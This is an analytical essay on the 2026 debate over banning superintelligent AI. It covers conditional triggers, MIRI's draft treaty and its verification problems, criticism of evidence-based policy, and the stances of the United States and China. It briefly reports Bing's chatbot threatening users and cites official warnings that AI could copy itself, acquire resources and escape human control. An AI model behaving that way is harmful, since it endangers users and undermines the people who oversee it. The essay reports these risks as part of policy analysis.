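Individuals are also hard to classify. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton wrote in favour of automatic triggers and also signed the call to prohibit superintelligence. The two are consistent if they regard triggers as a minimum that governments might accept, much as Karnofsky defended company policies while preferring a global pause. Because the same person can support both, counting signatures doesn't measure support for the conditional position.

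### Motives that others attribute to them

Critics suspect the developers of using safety to protect their position. Krasodomski (2026), in *Is AI really getting out of control?*, advises readers to take Anthropic's September warning seriously, but not to let it become cover for entrenching American laboratories or escalating the rivalry with Beijing. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times called Anthropic's appeal for a slowdown a "Cold War" tactic. Catherine Thorbecke, in The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), calls the phrase "pace the frontier" incredibly hollow, although it had won rare agreement from Sam Altman and Elon Musk.

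Some evidence supports the charge. Amodei wants to keep export controls on chips, which hold back Chinese competitors, and Anthropic was selling shares while it warned of danger. But a company interested only in its lead would be unlikely to have postponed training its next model by six weeks. Anthropic's behaviour is consistent with a mixture of real concern and commercial interest, and the public record does not show how much each contributed.

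Bilge (2026), in *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI*, relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI had dismantled its Preparedness team, which judged whether models had reached dangerous levels. OpenAI had just announced that it could no longer rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, the highest rating in its framework, in one of its models. Bilge works with the campaign group ControlAI and has strong reason to stress this. Other staff may also have taken over the tests, but the timing is still poor for a company that asks outsiders to trust its thresholds.

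Some of the suspicion falls on people outside the companies. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the best ways of doing good, has supplied much of the money for research on AI risk. Williams (2026) argues in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that the movement has grown too close to AI companies and too willing to hand the future to AI. One documented link is Karnofsky's family ties to Anthropic, which he disclosed. Such ties may explain why some people prefer company commitments to a ban, but they do not explain why scientists and heads of government with no stake in the companies signed, and they do not refute the argument about uncertainty.

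### The case for prohibition first

The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Its supporters range from Susan Rice, a former Democratic national security adviser, to Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that legislators had proposed bans in the United States and Britain by September 2026.

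Miotti (2026), the founder of ControlAI, makes a full political case for a treaty in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*. Miotti argues that the world's security arrangements assume people control the most dangerous weapons, but a superintelligent system would pursue its own aims. No country would gain from a technology that could overpower every government, including its own. Miotti adds that alignment research lags far behind capabilities, and that even if one scientist solved alignment, another company or country could still build an unsafe system.

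Supporters of conditional rules want time to build better ways of checking compliance, but Miotti thinks checking is easiest now. One Taiwanese manufacturer makes almost all of the most advanced chips and depends on machines from one Dutch company, and large data centres are visible from space. Within a few years, better algorithms and smaller chips may let someone build superintelligence with too little equipment for anyone to notice. If the trigger comes late, states could therefore be unable to enforce the response. This is a serious problem for the conditional position, and tracking chips before the trigger, as the Conditional AI Safety Treaty would do, solves only part of it.

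After the summer's attacks, Miotti's *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026) urged governments to act now "instead of waiting for another warning shot". By then, several of the conditions proposed by supporters of triggers had arguably been met and no government had halted anything, so those supporters have to explain which further warning would be enough.

In RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, argues that Britain should ban superintelligence on its own soil and then assemble a coalition. He compares the situation with the first nuclear test. Some scientists feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, so they calculated the risk, found it extremely small and went ahead. Today's scientists have no such calculation for superintelligence, and many warn that they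 know no way to control a system more intelligent than people. Browne praises AISI but thinks its voluntary tests cannot protect the country. The lack of a calculation is a good reason for caution, but it does not show how large the risk is.

Prohibition reverses the burden of evidence, so that missing or ambiguous results keep the ban in place instead of favouring the developer. The choice can be put as simple arithmetic. If stopping a safe system costs *D*, continuing with a catastrophic one costs *L*, and the chance of catastrophe is *p*, then stopping is the better choice when *p* is greater than

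*D* / (*D* + *L*)

If *L* is 99 times *D*, stopping makes sense at any risk above 1 per cent. Someone who expects extinction will put *L* much higher. Two people who agree that catastrophe is unlikely may therefore still disagree about a ban. The formula cannot settle the dispute, because critics doubt that anyone can estimate *p*, and a ban that lasts for decades makes *D* larger.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is more confident about the danger than this arithmetic requires. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) states its researchers' view that building smarter-than-human AI this decade would lead to an unprecedented catastrophe. In March 2023, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued in TIME against waiting for a threshold, because the important thresholds may not be obvious and nobody can calculate in advance what happens when. He refrained from signing that month's pause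 letter because he thought it asked for too little.

### MIRI's draft treaty

The institute turned this argument into a draft treaty. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, compares present policy to driving towards a cliff in fog and recommends braking while no one knows where the cliff is. The draft he presented had 16 articles and would create an international agency to enforce a ban on large training runs and monitor medium-sized ones. Countries would move any group of chips more powerful than about eight Nvidia H100s (some $200,000 to $300,000 worth) into facilities the agency could monitor. The agency would also track new chips from the factories that make them. Scher thinks there are about three such factories.

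The draft restricts AI research as well as computation, because researchers could still find better algorithms if only computation were limited. A state that suspected another of hiding a data centre could ask for a challenge inspection, as members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can. Scher's options for dealing with a state that refused to comply range from sanctions to destroying infrastructure.

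Inspectors would also have to tell permitted work from forbidden work inside a data centre. One method is to limit the flow of data between groups of chips. This would hinder a large training run much more than a model answering users' questions, because only the training run needs the groups to exchange results constantly. Inspectors could also repeat a small part of a declared calculation and compare the results. A third method would have the chips report on themselves, but a state that owns the chips might tamper with them.

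Scher thinks big data centres are easy to find and smaller ones much harder, and he calls verification of the research ban one of the plan's weak points. Most of the methods were at an early stage. These problems cast some doubt on Miotti's confidence that monitoring is possible now. They matter less for a permanent inspection system that starts with the largest sites than for a complete ban, which also has to detect the small ones.

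He also expects political trouble. The treaty that banned ozone-damaging chemicals affected a market of about $10 billion, while Nvidia's shares alone were worth $4 trillion in 2025. The two figures measure different things, but governments would have much more to give up with AI.

Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation objects to the condition for lifting the ban. According to Marketing AI Institute, he asks how anyone could prove superintelligence safe without building it. If nobody can, he argues, governments would need an approved institution to build it in, and a group of states that already have armies and police would then control the most powerful technology ever made. He calls this perhaps the worst way to build it. Supporters of a ban could reply that they would accept a permanent one, or that researchers can learn a good deal from weaker systems. The second reply is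 harder for MIRI to make, because its treaty would restrict much of that research.

Others want to slow AI development without stopping it completely. The AI Futures Project, which published a gloomy forecast of AI development in 2025, proposed in July 2026 to delay superintelligence until 2040. Its researchers think people cannot prevent superintelligence but can gain time to prepare for it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Two organisers of the red lines call joined AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), which asks governments to limit recursive self-improvement. This is a narrower target than superintelligence, and companies are already working on it.

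### Demands for evidence and the delay they cause

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, by Casper and colleagues, who also value evidence, is the most detailed criticism of waiting for proof. It describes a varied coalition that wants a high standard of evidence before governments commit themselves. Members of Congress opposed a Californian safety bill, arguing that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from AI. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that estimating the probability of disaster is not meaningful without past data. The investor Martin Casado wants new rules only once people understand what AI adds to the risks of existing computer systems.

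Casper and colleagues reply that the available evidence is biased towards inaction. Companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on its causes. Researchers also study what is easy to measure, and benchmarks often predict social effects poorly. Past success can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine times before it exploded in 1986. Companies that would be regulated also pay for much of the research.

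They separate two kinds of rule. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, and incomplete understanding can be a fair reason to postpone them. Process rules govern how developers work, for example by requiring records. For these, ignorance is a reason to act, because the rules produce the missing knowledge. Their 15 goals, all of this second kind, amount to:

- a public institute that studies risks and tests systems
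- registration of frontier models, including those a developer never releases
- records of each model's purpose, scale and security, of the computing power behind it and of how to shut it down
- risk assessments by the developer and by outsiders, with plans to reduce the risks
- monitoring after release, and prompt reports of serious incidents
- publication of redacted documents, with full versions for regulators, and permission for courts to compare one developer's records with another's
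- labels on AI-generated content
- protection and incentives for whistleblowers

Records matter so much because companies have reasons not to keep them. Lawyers commonly advise firms against writing down possible dangers, since an opponent may use the documents in court. If every developer must document its risks, a company can no longer protect itself by leaving them unwritten, and a careless company looks bad beside its competitors.

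By February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine of the 15 measures and China three, by the researchers' count. Britain and the United States had each adopted one, a testing institute.

Casper and colleagues also question motives, and here they cite facts. Five of the 17 people who wrote *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* had industry ties that the article did not disclose. The five included a vice-president at Meta and founders of several AI companies. In October 2024 a note was added that some authors had unlisted affiliations, but the article still did not name them. This is a failure of disclosure, but it does not prove that those five wanted delay, and it has no bearing on the other 12.

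Supporters of evidence-based policy have a reasonable answer to the substance of this criticism. They asked for a high standard only before "highly committal" policy, and they too called for incident reporting, monitoring and a registry. Their 2025 article in Science was largely about how governments can expand the evidence. The groups also overlap. Dawn Song co-wrote both evidence papers and the Science paper that called for automatic triggers, and Casper and colleagues thank her and Rishi Bommasani, who led the evidence papers, for discussions. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether governments should compel developers to produce evidence, and how soon.

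A commentator in Transformer wants the law to require companies to write if-then commitments and keep them, because he thinks they will ignore promises that nobody enforces. But he considers it premature for the law to dictate what those commitments say, because too little is known about which AI abilities to look for and how to test for them.

Some opponents object even to process rules, saying that paperwork burdens developers and that disclosure makes stricter laws more likely. The first complaint is weak because large companies have already promised to take most of these steps. The second may well be true, but stricter laws would then follow because legislators had read the disclosures and found them worrying. The criticism in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* therefore applies mainly to people who wait without preparing. It strengthens the version of the conditional position that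 makes preparation a legal duty and weakens the version that leaves it to companies.

### The American position

Aguirre reported that President Trump rejected international AI governance at the UN in September 2026. His reason appears to be competition with China, since The Straits Times had reported shortly before that he was dismissing predictions of doom to protect the American lead.

At home, the Trump administration prefers voluntary arrangements. An executive order of 2 June lets developers give the federal government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. It expressly rules out compulsory licences or permits and, as Brookings notes, does not mention testing. Three days later, Trump ordered agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products.

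The administration objects to arrangements that would let other countries restrict American developers, but it still restricts them itself and signs some international texts. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public, the administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from it, and Miotti reports that Anthropic had to disable both that model and Mythos. In June the United States and 34 other countries signed a joint statement favouring growth through AI.

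There is a reasonable case for that objection. A country with three-quarters of the largest AI supercomputers would give up more than any other under common limits, and states with no frontier developers would hold most of the votes in an international body. Inspectors might pass secrets to a rival. The body could also be slow to reverse a mistaken halt or, as Ball fears, concentrate power that is now spread among several companies. A large lead also has some value for safety, because a country that is far ahead can slow down without being overtaken.

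The last argument works only if the leader slows down when it should. Washington has not said what evidence would lead it to slow down, and a race gives it reasons to keep putting off the decision. The case for advantage also assumes that whoever builds the most capable system will control it, which Miotti and Browne deny. Better evidence on that question could change a nationalist's mind without changing their values.

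### China's official position

Chinese authorities have described loss of control over AI as a real possibility since at least September 2024. A safety framework published that month under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China did not rule out future AI acquiring resources, copying itself and competing with people for control. The 2025 version added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and made preventing loss of control a principle of governance. The Straits Times cites a later expert commentary on the regulator's website that mentions threats to human survival. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping said AI should "always remain under human control".

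Some of this has become practical guidance. Joint guidelines on AI agents from May 2026 call for developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, and leave final decisions to users. Chinese standards allow developers to commission outside safety assessments, but the Chinese government has not proposed the kind of embedded evaluators Anthropic wants. Officials were also preparing broader legislation.

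China's leaders do not conclude from this that development should slow down. Beijing dismissed Anthropic's September warnings as "fearmongering". Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote that American models such as Mythos could endanger China's critical infrastructure. Thorbecke thinks Beijing's more immediate worry is that people will use AI to tear society apart.

In mid-November, an essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. jacquesthibs (2026), in the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence*, reports that Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment judged that no outlet of such authority had used stronger words about existential risk. The essay does not call for a slowdown, and it may express the journal's own opinion rather than a change of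 policy. Some Chinese readers also take "intelligence explosion" more loosely, to mean a burst of intelligence.

Chinese companies are pursuing recursive self-improvement. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". To jacquesthibs, Chinese developers seem to take human-level AI seriously but think less about systems far beyond it.

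Beijing differs from Washington most clearly over institutions. By the end of July, 29 countries had signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed in 2025 and which would probably be based in Shanghai. China presents it as a way to share the benefits of AI. The organization would also give Beijing influence over the rules, and its rivals can fairly suspect that this is a motive, since the United States builds its own partnerships for similar reasons. China thus accepts the preparatory half of the conditional position more readily than the United States does, at least in its official texts, but it has not named a finding that would oblige a Chinese company to stop.

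Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the Qiushi essay. The next day Trump said of superintelligence that "it may be too super", and that he and Xi "agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails". His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, added that the two leaders had agreed to keep people involved in military decisions. An understanding between two leaders is compatible with Trump's rejection of an international scheme, because it gives no one else a vote. China's record of the meeting is short and does not specify the guardrails.
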